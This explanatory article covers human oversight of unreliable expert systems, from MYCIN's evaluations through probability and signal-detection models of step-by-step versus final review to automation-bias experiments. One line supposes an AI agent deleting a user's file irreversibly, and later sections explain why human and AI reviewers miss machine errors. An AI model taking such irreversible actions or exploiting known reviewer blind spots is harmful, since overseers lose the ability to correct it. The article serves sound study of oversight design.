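# Human oversight of unreliable expert systems: step-by-step review and the alternative designs

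## Fallible expert systems and the people who check them

An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice or makes specialist decisions. The early ones, from the mid-1960s on, applied rules that programmers had worked out with human experts; today an AI model that has learned from data often does the same job. These programs can be right in most cases and badly wrong in a few, so the hospitals, companies and agencies that use them usually have a person check the output, a practice commonly called human oversight. The person may check every intermediate conclusion, only the finished answer, or only some of the cases. Since the 1980s researchers have asked which of these arrangements improves the result, and whether dividing the work in some other way would improve it more.

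### MYCIN and its approval rating

MYCIN is a much-studied early case. A group at Stanford University developed it in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics, first for bacterial infections of the blood and later for meningitis. Its developers explain the design in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*. The program's knowledge base held rules of the form "if the evidence supports A and B, conclude that there is evidence for C". *Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Oncology* puts the number of rules at about 500. The inference engine chained the rules together, mostly by working backwards. To find out about C, it looked for a rule that concludes C. If that rule needed B, it looked for a rule that concludes B, and if that one needed A, it asked the physician about A. A consultation was therefore a series of questions, followed by a list of likely organisms and a drug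 recommendation.

The group had first planned a program that would monitor prescriptions and warn physicians about inappropriate ones. This monitor would have needed data from three separate Stanford computers. A consultation program was appealing partly because physicians would enter the data by hand, so nobody had to link the computers.

Physicians needed help prescribing antibiotics. The developers cite a 1972 survey by Roberts and Visconti at a 500-bed community hospital, in which an expert panel judged 13% of antibiotic treatments rational and 66% clearly irrational.

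In the first formal study of MYCIN, five faculty members and fellows from Stanford's infectious disease division each reviewed 15 cases. Each ran one case through the program and then read printouts of its questions and advice for the other 14. The forms asked for judgments at several points: whether the patient needed treatment, which organisms mattered, what they were, which drugs would cover them, and how good the consultation was overall. *The Problem of Evaluation*, written by MYCIN's developers, reports that the evaluators' approval was just under 75%.

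That number measures how often specialists agreed with MYCIN. The developers decided against judging it by the organism that the laboratory eventually identified, because no expert might expect a rare organism, or by the patient's recovery, because patients can die despite good treatment or recover despite bad treatment. MYCIN therefore counted as correct if it agreed with the experts, even when they were all wrong. The evaluators also knew that they were judging a computer, and there were signs that they held it to a stricter standard than a human consultant. Nobody knew what a good specialist would have scored. The developers had wanted 90% before any clinical use and were disappointed with 75%.

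A second study, with half of its ten evaluators from outside Stanford, again gave about 75%. The third, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), added a comparison with human prescribers. It collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases: MYCIN's, those of eight people at Stanford, and the treatment that the patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then rated them without knowing that one prescriber was a program. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions and, on average, 55.5% of those by the five Stanford faculty members. *The Problem of Evaluation* later found that any two evaluators disagreed about whether a prescription was acceptable roughly four times in ten. A checker's rejection therefore does not prove that the machine made an error. In one case that MYCIN "lost", four of the eight evaluators had themselves prescribed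 the same penicillin, while the other four wanted a second drug with it and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable.

Ten cases make a small sample. More important here, all three studies tested MYCIN alone, and none compared physicians who consulted it with physicians who did not. The program never entered routine practice, which *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality* attributes to the time needed to enter data, the lack of personal computers and ethical concerns.

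### What can go wrong, and for whom

The case for a human checker is that expert systems can fail in ways that an average score hides. John McCarthy (1996), one of the founders of AI research, gave the example of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN would recommend only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. Such a system is called brittle because it fails in situations its designers did not anticipate, often without warning. McCarthy assumed that the physician would know to treat the diarrhoea. He had already concluded in a draft abstract, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), that as long as programs lack common sense, a human has to judge whether a program is usable in the situation at hand.

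Whether the physician catches the mistake, and how the patient fares, depend on both the physician and the program. Joint performance is the accuracy, time and cost of the pair. With MYCIN, it includes the share of patients who end up on a suitable drug and the minutes of typing required. Suppose the program alone would choose well for 80 patients in 100 and the physician alone for 75. If together they choose well for 85, they show complementarity, which means they perform better together than either does alone. If together they choose well for 78, the program has helped the physician, but patients would have done better with the program alone.

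Over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong machine output, is one way to lose those patients. The physician reads "tetracycline", prescribes it and does nothing about the diarrhoea. Under-reliance is the rejection of correct output. In one of the meningitis cases, two of the eight evaluators rejected the tuberculosis drugs MYCIN recommended, though the majority endorsed them. A physician who rejected those drugs when treating a patient who had tuberculosis would be under-relying on the program.

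### Woods's objection to the usual arrangement

David Woods, then at the Westinghouse Research and Development Center, argued that designers should build and judge the user and the machine together, and that most were building only the machine. His *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) describes a hypothetical computer consultant much like MYCIN. The user opens a session and supplies the data the machine requests. The machine then offers a solution, perhaps with an explanation, and the user accepts or overrides it. All the design effort has gone into how the machine reaches its solution. The user only gathers data for the machine and filters its answers, and so serves as an interface between the machine and the world. Woods quotes two designers who even proposed winning physicians' acceptance by letting them enter facts they thought important when the program made no use of those facts.

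The filtering troubled Woods most. The user remains responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to override the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject its answer. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double-bind and saw two ways users might escape it. Some always reject the machine's answer, and find or invent grounds for calling it unreliable. Others never override it, because the consequences for them of doing so wrongly would be too serious. In both cases, the user no longer separates good answers from bad ones. Referring a case to a human specialist seldom creates this bind, since the specialist usually takes over both the case and the responsibility for it.

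Woods cited earlier observations of the double-bind in industrial automation and in simpler decision aids, which give advice or analysis to a person who decides. His article was an analysis and reported no experiment. He conceded that researchers knew very little about what makes people good or bad at filtering another party's solutions. He also asked how users would keep the expertise needed for filtering once the machine did the work that builds it. In his view, the person and machine together would probably do no better than the machine alone, and might do worse.

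One plausible way to filter an expert system's advice is to solve the problem oneself and compare the answers. Woods called this a redundant architecture, by analogy with equipment in which a second unit duplicates the first. Redundancy helps against lapses of memory or consistency, which affect only one party. It helps less if person and machine reason in the same way from the same data, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In a diverse architecture, the second party contributes something different. For example, the physician draws up the plan and the program checks for side effects, missing prerequisites or test results that the physician has overlooked. Woods thought designers chose redundancy too often, though he did not claim that diversity is always better. He wanted them to find out first what goes wrong in existing practice.

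He also quotes an account of an integrated circuit designer whose program lays out all but five of the wires. The designer has to finish the job without knowing why the program put anything where it did, and must rethink the whole problem from the beginning.

### Steps, and where a person can enter

That engineer came in at the end of a long process and could see only its result. A step is an intermediate conclusion or action that later parts of the process depend on. Choosing an antibiotic takes four steps: deciding whether the patient has an infection that needs treatment, working out which organisms may be causing it, listing the drugs that might work, and picking the best one given the patient's allergies and kidney function. An error in one step affects the steps after it. If the patient has tuberculosis but it is missing from the list of organisms, checking carefully for allergies will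 not lead to the right drug.

A person can enter such a process at several points:

- Before the machine advises: the physician examines the patient and writes down a diagnosis, and only then looks at the program's.
- At each step: the physician accepts, rejects or corrects the finding that the infection needs treatment before the program goes on to the organism, and so on down to the drug. This is step-by-step review.
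- At the end: the physician accepts, rejects or corrects only the finished recommendation. This is final review.
- On selected cases: the program decides some cases by itself and passes the others to a physician, under a rule known as deferral.

Each of MYCIN's steps is a conclusion, and nothing happens to the patient until a physician acts on it, but other machines act on their own. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) distinguished a decision aid, which sits beside an operator and answers questions, from supervisory control, in which a computer stands between the operator and the process, and the operator plans, gives instructions, monitors and intervenes. An AI agent, which is an AI model that carries out a task through a series of actions with software tools, makes its user a supervisor in this sense. The physician can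 still correct a wrong guess about the organism before anyone gives a drug, but the user may be unable to recover a file that an agent has deleted.

### How much power a review gives

Two people who both "review" a machine's work may have very different powers over it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) defines the difference precisely using computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. It treats the arrangement as a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Mathematicians call this source an oracle. Here the oracle is a person, and the theory does not assume that the person is right or even consistent. The important concept is the real query, a question to which different answers leave the program with different sets of possible outputs. Stopping the program altogether does not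 count as an output.

Trivial monitoring involves no real query. For example, a route planner shows the driver a single route, which she can take or leave. In mathematical terms, the machine computes a total function, and the person plays no part in it. Endpoint action has exactly one real query, whose answer is the output, as when the planner shows several routes and the driver picks one. This corresponds to a many-one reduction. Involved interaction has more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and corresponds to a Turing reduction. For example, the driver says that she wants to visit her sibling, and the planner prompts her to say when, with whom and with what luggage. Each question depends on her earlier answers, and the result may be advice to take the train.

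Under this classification, a physician who reviews four steps but can only approve each one or end the session is still a trivial monitor, because she faces no real query. Her role becomes involved interaction only if she can correct a step and the program continues from her correction. The classification concerns outputs, so it leaves out the harm that a person prevents by stopping an agent early, though Chiodo and colleagues grant that stopping a machine is a crucial safety role. The entry box that Woods found in the literature of the 1980s, where users enter facts that the program ignores, does not count as involved interaction either.

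Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because, with a given person, a machine that can keep asking questions can solve more problems than one that asks once, and every question reveals something of what the machine is doing. It also suits human limits, since people can answer twenty yes-or-no questions fairly easily but have no hope of choosing well among a million finished routes, a mathematically similar task. This is a theoretical argument about what a set-up makes possible, and only experiments can show how often a tired person gets the twentieth answer right. Chiodo and colleagues list fatigue and accumulating bias among the hazards of long interactions. They also find that accountability suffers as the contributions of person and machine intertwine, because a bad result becomes harder to trace to anyone's decision.

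MYCIN shows another weakness in counting queries. Many of its questions about symptoms and cultures met the definition of a real query, because the answers could change the recommendation. But users who answered them were doing the kind of data gathering in which Woods considered the machine to be in control.

An older scheme describes how much of the work the machine takes over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level, from a machine that gives no help, through one that suggests an action and waits for approval, to one that acts and ignores the person. MYCIN did most of the analysis and proposed an action, while the physician collected the information and treated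 the patient.

A hospital considering step-by-step review could use the same hours of a specialist's time in other ways. The specialist could check each finished prescription once, carefully, or give full attention to the few patients whom the program handles badly. She could write down her own diagnosis first, have a program criticise her plan, or work with one that sets out the evidence and recommends nothing. MYCIN's score of 75% looked poor until other specialists judged Stanford's own faculty in the same way. Likewise, a claim that reviewing every step improves decisions is incomplete unless it states what the review is being compared with.

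## When checking raises accuracy: a probability model

Suppose a program is right 70% of the time and its user, working alone, would be right 60% of the time. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, used elementary probability to calculate how often the two would be right when working together. The paper, which dates from the late 1980s, covers any program that recommends a solution, including expert systems.

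In their example the user knows that the program makes mistakes, so she thinks about each recommendation before accepting or rejecting it, and ends up accepting half. Whenever she rejects one, she has to solve the problem herself in the time that is left, and she gets only 40% of those problems right. If she cannot tell good advice from bad, the half she accepts is no better than the half she rejects, and the pair's accuracy is

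0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55

She would have scored 60% by ignoring the program and 70% by accepting everything it recommended. Lost time explains only part of the loss of accuracy. If she were still right 60% of the time after a rejection, the pair would score 65%, better than she does alone but worse than the program alone. With the lost time included, she has to accept two-thirds of the advice just to match the 60% she scores alone.

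Lehner and colleagues considered several objections. One is that a user who knows the program is better than she is might accept all its advice. They thought this unlikely, because people hesitate to hand decisions to an algorithm they know is fallible. Another is that reading the program's reasoning might help the user solve the problem even when she rejects its conclusion. They replied that a program can show the same information without recommending anything, so this benefit does not come from the advice.

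They also defended the assumption that the user cannot tell good advice from bad. They argued that denying it means claiming that the less accurate problem solver can outperform the more accurate one before she has tried to solve the problem. That goes too far, because checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding one. McCarthy's physician did not need to be better than MYCIN at choosing antibiotics to see that a cholera patient also needed treatment for diarrhoea. But we can't assume that the user has this ability, and the rest of the calculation depends on how much of it she has.

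### Telling good advice from bad

Two numbers describe that ability. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer rejects, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct outputs she rejects. In the next version of the example, the user has a detection rate of 70% and a false-rejection rate of 30%.

Out of 100 problems, the program gets 70 right. She accepts 49 of those answers and rejects 21, and then solves 8.4 of the 21 correctly herself. The program gets the other 30 wrong. She rejects 21 of those and again solves 8.4 correctly. That makes 65.8 correct answers, or about 66%.

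Lehner and colleagues present this as more than making up for the drawbacks of evaluating and rejecting advice. That is true compared with the 60% she would score alone, but the pair's accuracy is still below the 70% she would get by accepting everything. For the pair to beat the program here, her detection rate must be more than 3.5 times her false-rejection rate, and it is only 2.3 times as high. A user who rejected 90% of the bad advice and 10% of the good would raise the pair's accuracy to about 77%.

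In their own example of such a discriminating user, the program is weaker and is right only 55% of the time. Together, the user and the program are right 68% of the time, which is better than either alone.

The user can also choose when to ask. Suppose she first predicts whether she would solve each problem, and her predictions are right 70% of the time. If she expects to succeed, she works without seeing the advice. Otherwise she accepts the program's recommendation. Of the 60 problems in 100 that she would solve, she keeps 42 and passes 18 to the program, which gets 12.6 of them right. Of the 40 that she would get wrong, she passes 28 to the program, which gets 19.6 right. In total, 74.2 problems are solved correctly, although she never evaluates any advice. The calculation assumes that predicting takes no time and that the program does equally well on problems she finds easy and hard.

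Lehner and colleagues concluded that designers should help users recognise when the program or the user is likely to be wrong. They cited an earlier experiment by Lehner and Zirk in which even a basic understanding of how an expert system worked led to dramatic improvement. A program could also flag advice that may be unreliable, such as when important data are missing. They noted that developers trying to get a product adopted have little reason to advertise its weaknesses.

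### When person and machine make the same mistakes

If the program is right 70% of the time and the user 60%, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will be right on 88% of problems. No method of choosing between their answers can do better. If instead the program solves every problem that the user can solve, the limit is the program's own 70%.

Lehner and colleagues try to show the effect of such overlap, but they use the wrong baseline. They return to the user who rejects 70% of bad advice and 30% of good advice, and give her score with independent errors as 68%. That figure belongs to the example with the weaker program, and the correct one is 65.8%. They then assume complete overlap, obtain 67%, and report a small loss, although 67% is a small gain over the correct baseline.

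The reason is that their overlap example also raises the user's accuracy when she works problems herself, from 40% to 60% across all problems. If her overall accuracy after a rejection stays at 40%, she solves only problems that the program also solves, and the pair scores 61%, so overlap lowers the pair's accuracy by about five percentage points. If her accuracy is 60% both with and without overlap, the pair's accuracy falls further, from 74% to 67%. So they were right that an expert system built to imitate human experts may be a poor partner for one, and the effect is larger than they reported.

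Review also cannot help when the overlap is complete. The user is then wrong whenever the program is wrong, so even with an excellent detection rate, she only replaces one wrong answer with another.

Elvers and ElRif (1997) report similar evidence from an experiment in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*. People watched a system for abnormal states alongside an automatic alarm, while also doing an easy or difficult tracking task. The person and the alarm watched the same information, partly different information or entirely separate information. The more their information overlapped, the worse they jointly distinguished normal from abnormal states. This supports Woods's preference for diverse architectures in at least some cases. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, also treat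 diversity between user and program as a dependability issue.

### From one answer to ten steps

A program's intermediate conclusions are also advice, as Lehner and colleagues said explicitly. If the user regards some kind of partial analysis as infallible, she should accept it without deliberating; otherwise, the same arithmetic applies to it as to a final recommendation. Step-by-step review is therefore a series of small decisions of the kind they analysed, and each can raise or lower accuracy.

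They did not work out what happens over a series. The following extension is an illustration with invented rates. For a single step, let

- p be the chance that the machine gets the step right
- h be the reviewer's detection rate, and f her false-rejection rate
- r_w be the chance that the step ends up right after she rejects a wrong version
- r_c be the chance that it ends up right after she rejects a correct version.

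A reviewed step can be right because the machine got it right and she accepted it, because she rejected a correct version and then arrived at a correct one anyway, or because she rejected a wrong version and repaired it. Adding these up gives the accuracy of a reviewed step:

q = p(1 − f) + p f r_c + (1 − p) h r_w

Review helps only if q is greater than p, which requires

(1 − p) h r_w > p f (1 − r_c)

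The left side is the share of steps she repairs, and the right side is the share she spoils. A task that needs ten correct steps, each with the same chance of error, succeeds with probability p¹⁰ without review and q¹⁰ with it. In the table, the machine gets each step right 95% of the time.

| Arrangement | h | f | r_w | r_c | Chance of a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | – | – | – | 0.60 |
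| Good reviewer at every step | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| Poor reviewer at every step | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| One final review | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.71 |

The poor reviewer greatly lowers accuracy even though she accepts 85% of the correct steps. Correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so over ten steps she rejects about 1.4 correct ones and only 0.15 wrong ones. Even the good reviewer rejects slightly more correct steps than wrong ones, 0.48 against 0.35. She still raises accuracy because she nearly always recovers the right answer after rejecting a correct step.

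A more accurate machine is harder to improve on. The good reviewer raises accuracy only if the machine gets fewer than about 99.1% of steps right. At 99.5%, the machine would finish 95% of tasks correctly by itself, and her review would lower that to 93%. The poor reviewer raises accuracy only if the machine gets fewer than about 71% of steps right.

This also explains why one final review can do so well. The finished result is wrong 40% of the time, so a rejection is much more likely to be justified there than at any single step. But the figure of 0.71 assumes that the reviewer can correct half of the wrong results she rejects. After a ten-step process, she may have to rethink the whole problem, as Woods's circuit designer did. If she could correct only a fifth of the wrong results she rejected, final review would give about 0.63, hardly better than no review. The case for intervening earlier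 rests largely on the possibility that a wrong step is much easier to correct than a wrong result.

### The same formula with machine reviewers

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) uses the same condition for programs that check an AI agent's work, except that it replaces r_c with a breakage rate, the chance that a needless correction spoils a correct step. The paper also measures some of the rates, using 397 spreadsheets that an AI system edited and another program recalculated and checked. The checker flagged 8 of the 40 wrong spreadsheets and none of the 357 correct ones, and the system repaired 6 of the 8. The detection rate was therefore 20%, the repair rate 75%, and the observed false-rejection rate zero.

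In the ten-step illustration, those rates would raise the result from 0.60 to 0.65. The checker improves the outcome even though it misses four errors in five and catches fewer than the poor reviewer, who makes the outcome much worse. However, the measurement covers whole spreadsheets, and the formula's prediction that checking matters more in longer chains remains untested. Dastidar's company sells the system, which the paper states as a limitation.

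In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) counted how many wrong answers were corrected after review and how many right answers were made wrong. One AI model solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems, a reviewer accepted or rejected each solution, and the model revised the rejected ones once. Without review, 52 answers were right.

When the solver reviewed its own work, it rejected 41 of the 48 wrong answers, but also 18 of the 52 correct ones. It then corrected 9 wrong answers and spoiled 3 correct ones, which raised the score from 52 to 58, a gain that could be due to chance. When a model from another company did the review, it rejected 27 wrong answers and 1 correct one. The solver then corrected 12 answers and spoiled none, which raised the score to 64. This gain over no review was statistically significant, but the difference between the two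 reviewers was not. Review by a third, much weaker model doubled the computation required and changed no answers.

Self-review would have done more damage if the solver had not usually returned the same answer after a criticism. Self-review rejected 18 correct answers, and the solver changed 3 of them, all to wrong answers. If all 18 had become wrong, the score would have been 43. Tanveer calls the study a controlled pilot, and it gives no rates for people because the reviewers and the solver were all AI models. The reviewer that found the most errors did not produce the largest gain, which shows that a detection rate is not enough to judge a reviewer.

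### When the assumptions fail

The ten-step figures assume that errors are spread evenly over tasks, but errors often cluster. Suppose the machine gets every step right in half of all tasks and 90% of steps right in the other half. Its average step accuracy is still 95%, but it now completes 67% of tasks correctly without review instead of 60%. The good reviewer would raise this to 78% by checking every task. If she knew which tasks were hard and checked only those, she would raise it to 80%, because she can only introduce errors into the easy ones.

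Errors can also cause further errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave AI models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as more words came in. Larger models did the first addition almost perfectly, but even the best model tested without written-out reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more often the models made mistakes later, and making the models larger did not fix this. Models that reasoned at length before answering were not affected.

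This breaks the assumption of independent steps but affects the formula less than one might expect, because a task that needs every step to be right has already failed at its first uncorrected error. We can still multiply the chances that each step is right, given that all earlier steps were right. Those chances may fall as the task goes on. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell over many turns even when the record contained no errors, so later steps may need review more than early ones.

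When some errors are tolerable, it matters more whether errors spread from one step to the next. A report may still be useful with one wrong figure but not with twelve. Correcting an early error then prevents some later ones, so step-by-step review is worth more than the formula suggests, though how much more is difficult to estimate. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) examined a process in which a program first classified comments from reviews of scientific papers and then judged disputes between reviewers and authors. The error rate of the second stage was 31% when the classification was right and 47% when it was flawed. But the paper cautions against attributing the whole difference to transmitted errors. Some comments may be harder at both stages.

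If the process can recover from a mistake without review, for example because a later calculation exposes an error in an earlier one, the probability that the unreviewed result is correct is higher than p¹⁰, which leaves less room for review to improve accuracy.

The reviewer's own rates may also change from step to step. The table uses the same detection rate for the tenth step as for the first, as if she could give all ten checks her full attention. Her rates are also not independent of each other. The next section covers measured rates of human detection.

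### Sensitivity and the point of rejection

A reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1940s, separates a reviewer's tendency to reject from their ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. It assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of how likely it is to be wrong, and that these impressions form two bell curves, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the curves overlap because some correct outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine.

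The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′. Her response criterion is the degree of suspicion at which she rejects. Lowering the criterion raises both the detection rate and the false-rejection rate, and only greater sensitivity can raise one without the other. Researchers calculate sensitivity from the two rates:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. In the ten-step illustration, the good reviewer has a d′ of about 2.2 and the poor one about 0.5.

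Suppose a manager tells both reviewers to catch 90% of errors, and they do this by becoming more suspicious. The good reviewer's false-rejection rate rises from 5% to 19%, and the chance of a correct result falls from 0.76 to 0.72. The poor reviewer would have to reject 78% of all correct steps, and the whole chain would be correct about one time in fifty. The poor reviewer would do best to accept almost every step. Telling people to be more careful may only move their criterion.

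The best criterion depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard rule. Applied to review, it compares how likely an impression is to come from a wrong step and from a correct one. The reviewer should reject when that ratio exceeds

(p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − r_c) / r_w)

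This is about 2.4 for the good reviewer and about 15 for the poor one, whose sensitivity is so low that she almost never gets an impression that strong. When the machine improves, p rises, and every reviewer should demand stronger evidence before rejecting. People tend to adjust too little. Meyer and Kuchar describe a long series of experiments, from factory inspection to dental X-rays, in which participants did not shift their criterion far enough when the frequency of signals or the payoffs changed.

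They also calculated how much a person and a yes-or-no aid can gain from each other if the person weighs the aid's output perfectly and the two receive unrelated information. A good approximation is

d′ of the pair = √(d′_H² + d′_A² − 0.3 d′_H d′_A)

with H for the human and A for the aid. If each has a sensitivity of 1, the pair reaches 1.3. If one has 2 and the other 1, the pair reaches only 2.06. Where "yes" and "no" are equally common, this corresponds roughly to a rise from 69% to 74% correct in the case of equals, and from 84% to 85% when the partners are unequal.

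Under the same approximation, the original pair, with accuracies of 70% and 60%, would answer about 71% of yes-or-no questions correctly. That is far below 88%, because the person does not know which of them is right when they disagree. She can do better only with more information, such as a sense of which problems she is good at.

The possible gain is so small that a modest error in how much the person trusts the aid can eliminate it. If the person relies too much on a poor aid, the two together do worse than the person would alone, and if the person relies too little on a good aid, they do worse than the aid would alone. Participants in the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review made both errors, giving useful aids too little weight and continuing to respond to warnings unrelated to the state of the system. In many cases, the better of the two would have done better alone.

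A recommendation may also shift a person's criterion without making her better at the task. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others received recommendations from an AI model that was right 70% of the time. Those with recommendations needed less evidence to answer "yes", but their sensitivity was no greater and their accuracy did not differ significantly. An evaluation based on accuracy alone would have missed this shift, which matters if the extra "yes" answers are accusations against suspects.

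Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend the same framework for overseeing AI in high-risk uses and extend it to unfair outputs. A reviewer's detection rate for unfair outputs is undefined until someone chooses a standard of fairness, because that standard determines which outputs she should reject.

### Workload, and where to set the alarm

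So far the person has looked at everything, but in control rooms and on flight decks an automatic monitor often watches first and alerts the operator when something seems wrong. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled this as two detectors in series, each receiving a noisy signal, with some of the noise in common. They showed that the best alarm threshold for the operator and the alarm together depends on how busy the operator is. It is not the threshold at which the alarm performs best by itself, which is the one designers usually choose.

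The number of faults an operator finds depends on her workload as well as on the alarm, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 readings indicate a real fault. An alarm that catches 90% of faults and goes off for 20% of normal readings will sound 235 times, 45 of them for real faults. An operator who can investigate all 235 alarms will find all 45 faults. If she has other duties and can investigate only 60 alarms, chosen at random, she will find 11 or 12. Suppose a higher threshold makes the alarm catch 60% of faults and go off for 3% of normal readings, with no change in its underlying ability to tell the two apart. It will then sound about 58 times. The busy operator can investigate every alarm and will find 30 faults, more than twice as many as before, even though the alarm misses more of them.

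In his 1985 article, Woods drew a further consequence from this work: an alarm is better understood as evidence for the operator to weigh than as a verdict for her to accept or reject. That evidence quickly loses value if the alarm leans strongly towards one answer, even when it is a sensitive detector. If an alarm sounds nearly all the time, she learns little from hearing it. The same problem arises when a person must approve every step of a program's work. Each approval request looks the same whether the step is doubtful or routine, so she can't tell from the request which of the ten deserves her time.

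## Why people miss machine errors, and what final review adds

People sometimes accept a machine's mistake even when accurate instruments in front of them contradict it. In experiments, the share of participants who did so has ranged from under 5% to nearly all. Researchers have traced these errors to several causes, each of which calls for a different remedy: people defer to the machine, check less, lose alertness when the machine rarely fails, and get out of practice.

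### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in 1999. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), their study was the first to directly compare cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help.

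The 80 participants were students, and the cockpit was a simple simulation, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Participants used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched four gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight flights. Half the participants had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it missed six events and gave false instructions on six others. The researchers had told these participants that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

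Participants with the aid missed 41% of the six events that it overlooked, compared with 3% for participants without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its false instructions, although the gauges or the map showed that each one was wrong.

The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the group without it. On the averages in Skitka's report, participants with the aid responded correctly to 83 of the 88 events it got right and to between five and six of the 12 it got wrong. A machine that carried out the aid's instructions would have scored 88, so the participants added less than one point, even though they could see perfect instruments throughout.

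Trained pilots made the same kind of error. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, yet they later said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Skitka suggested that people do whatever takes the least effort, share responsibility with the computer as they would with a colleague, or treat it as an authority. In the student experiment, participants who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and participants who had relied on the aid may have described it that way afterwards.

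### Checking less, and looking without seeing

Reviewers miss errors when they skip the checks that would have revealed them. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch recorded people's mouse clicks to see which checks they made (*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, 2012).

The 56 participants, all engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve jammed or a sensor broke, they had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the system by hand during the one-minute repair. Each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it. Two to four readings were enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses, but for the most complex faults, participants also had to intervene in the system as a test.

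The researchers varied the degree of automation, meaning how much of the task the aid took over. One group of 14 had no aid, and the other three groups had aids that did progressively more. Everyone had trained for a day and passed a test, and the researchers had warned the aided groups to check each diagnosis. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over three 40-minute blocks, then gave its first wrong diagnosis.

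| What the aid did | Average time to identify a fault | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
| Also listed the actions to take | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Also carried them out, once the participant confirmed | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |

Thirteen of the 14 people without an aid found the true cause of that fault, so it was not especially difficult. The differences between the three aids in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. Several earlier experiments had found that wrong advice did more harm when the aid took over more of the task, but this one did not confirm that.

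Participants confirmed diagnoses faster with the most automated aid, although all the aids gave the same diagnoses. In an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues with nearly the same task, the most automated aid waited for a fixed interval and then acted unless the operator vetoed it. Participants with that aid spent more time checking than those with a less automated one, possibly because they gained nothing by hurrying, whereas in the newer experiment a quick confirmation started the repair sooner.

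Skipped checks explain only some of the errors. On average, participants opened more than 90% of the readings they needed, and 11 of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all of them. Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that those who missed it had looked at the figures without taking them in.

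A second experiment, with 88 students and only the most automated aid, tested this suspicion. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the participant filled in a questionnaire about what the readings had been. Eleven people accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had skipped necessary checks, and the other five had opened everything. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, but the display had shown a much lower flow. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

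Mosier, Skitka and Heers found similar false memories among professional pilots, who were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. An organisation that audits its reviewers by logging which screens they open would have judged the 11 people in Manzey's first experiment to be thorough.

### Rare failures and fading skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then rely on people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Research on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when little happens on it. A person who only watches also loses the skill needed to take over. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may therefore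 need the greatest investment in training.

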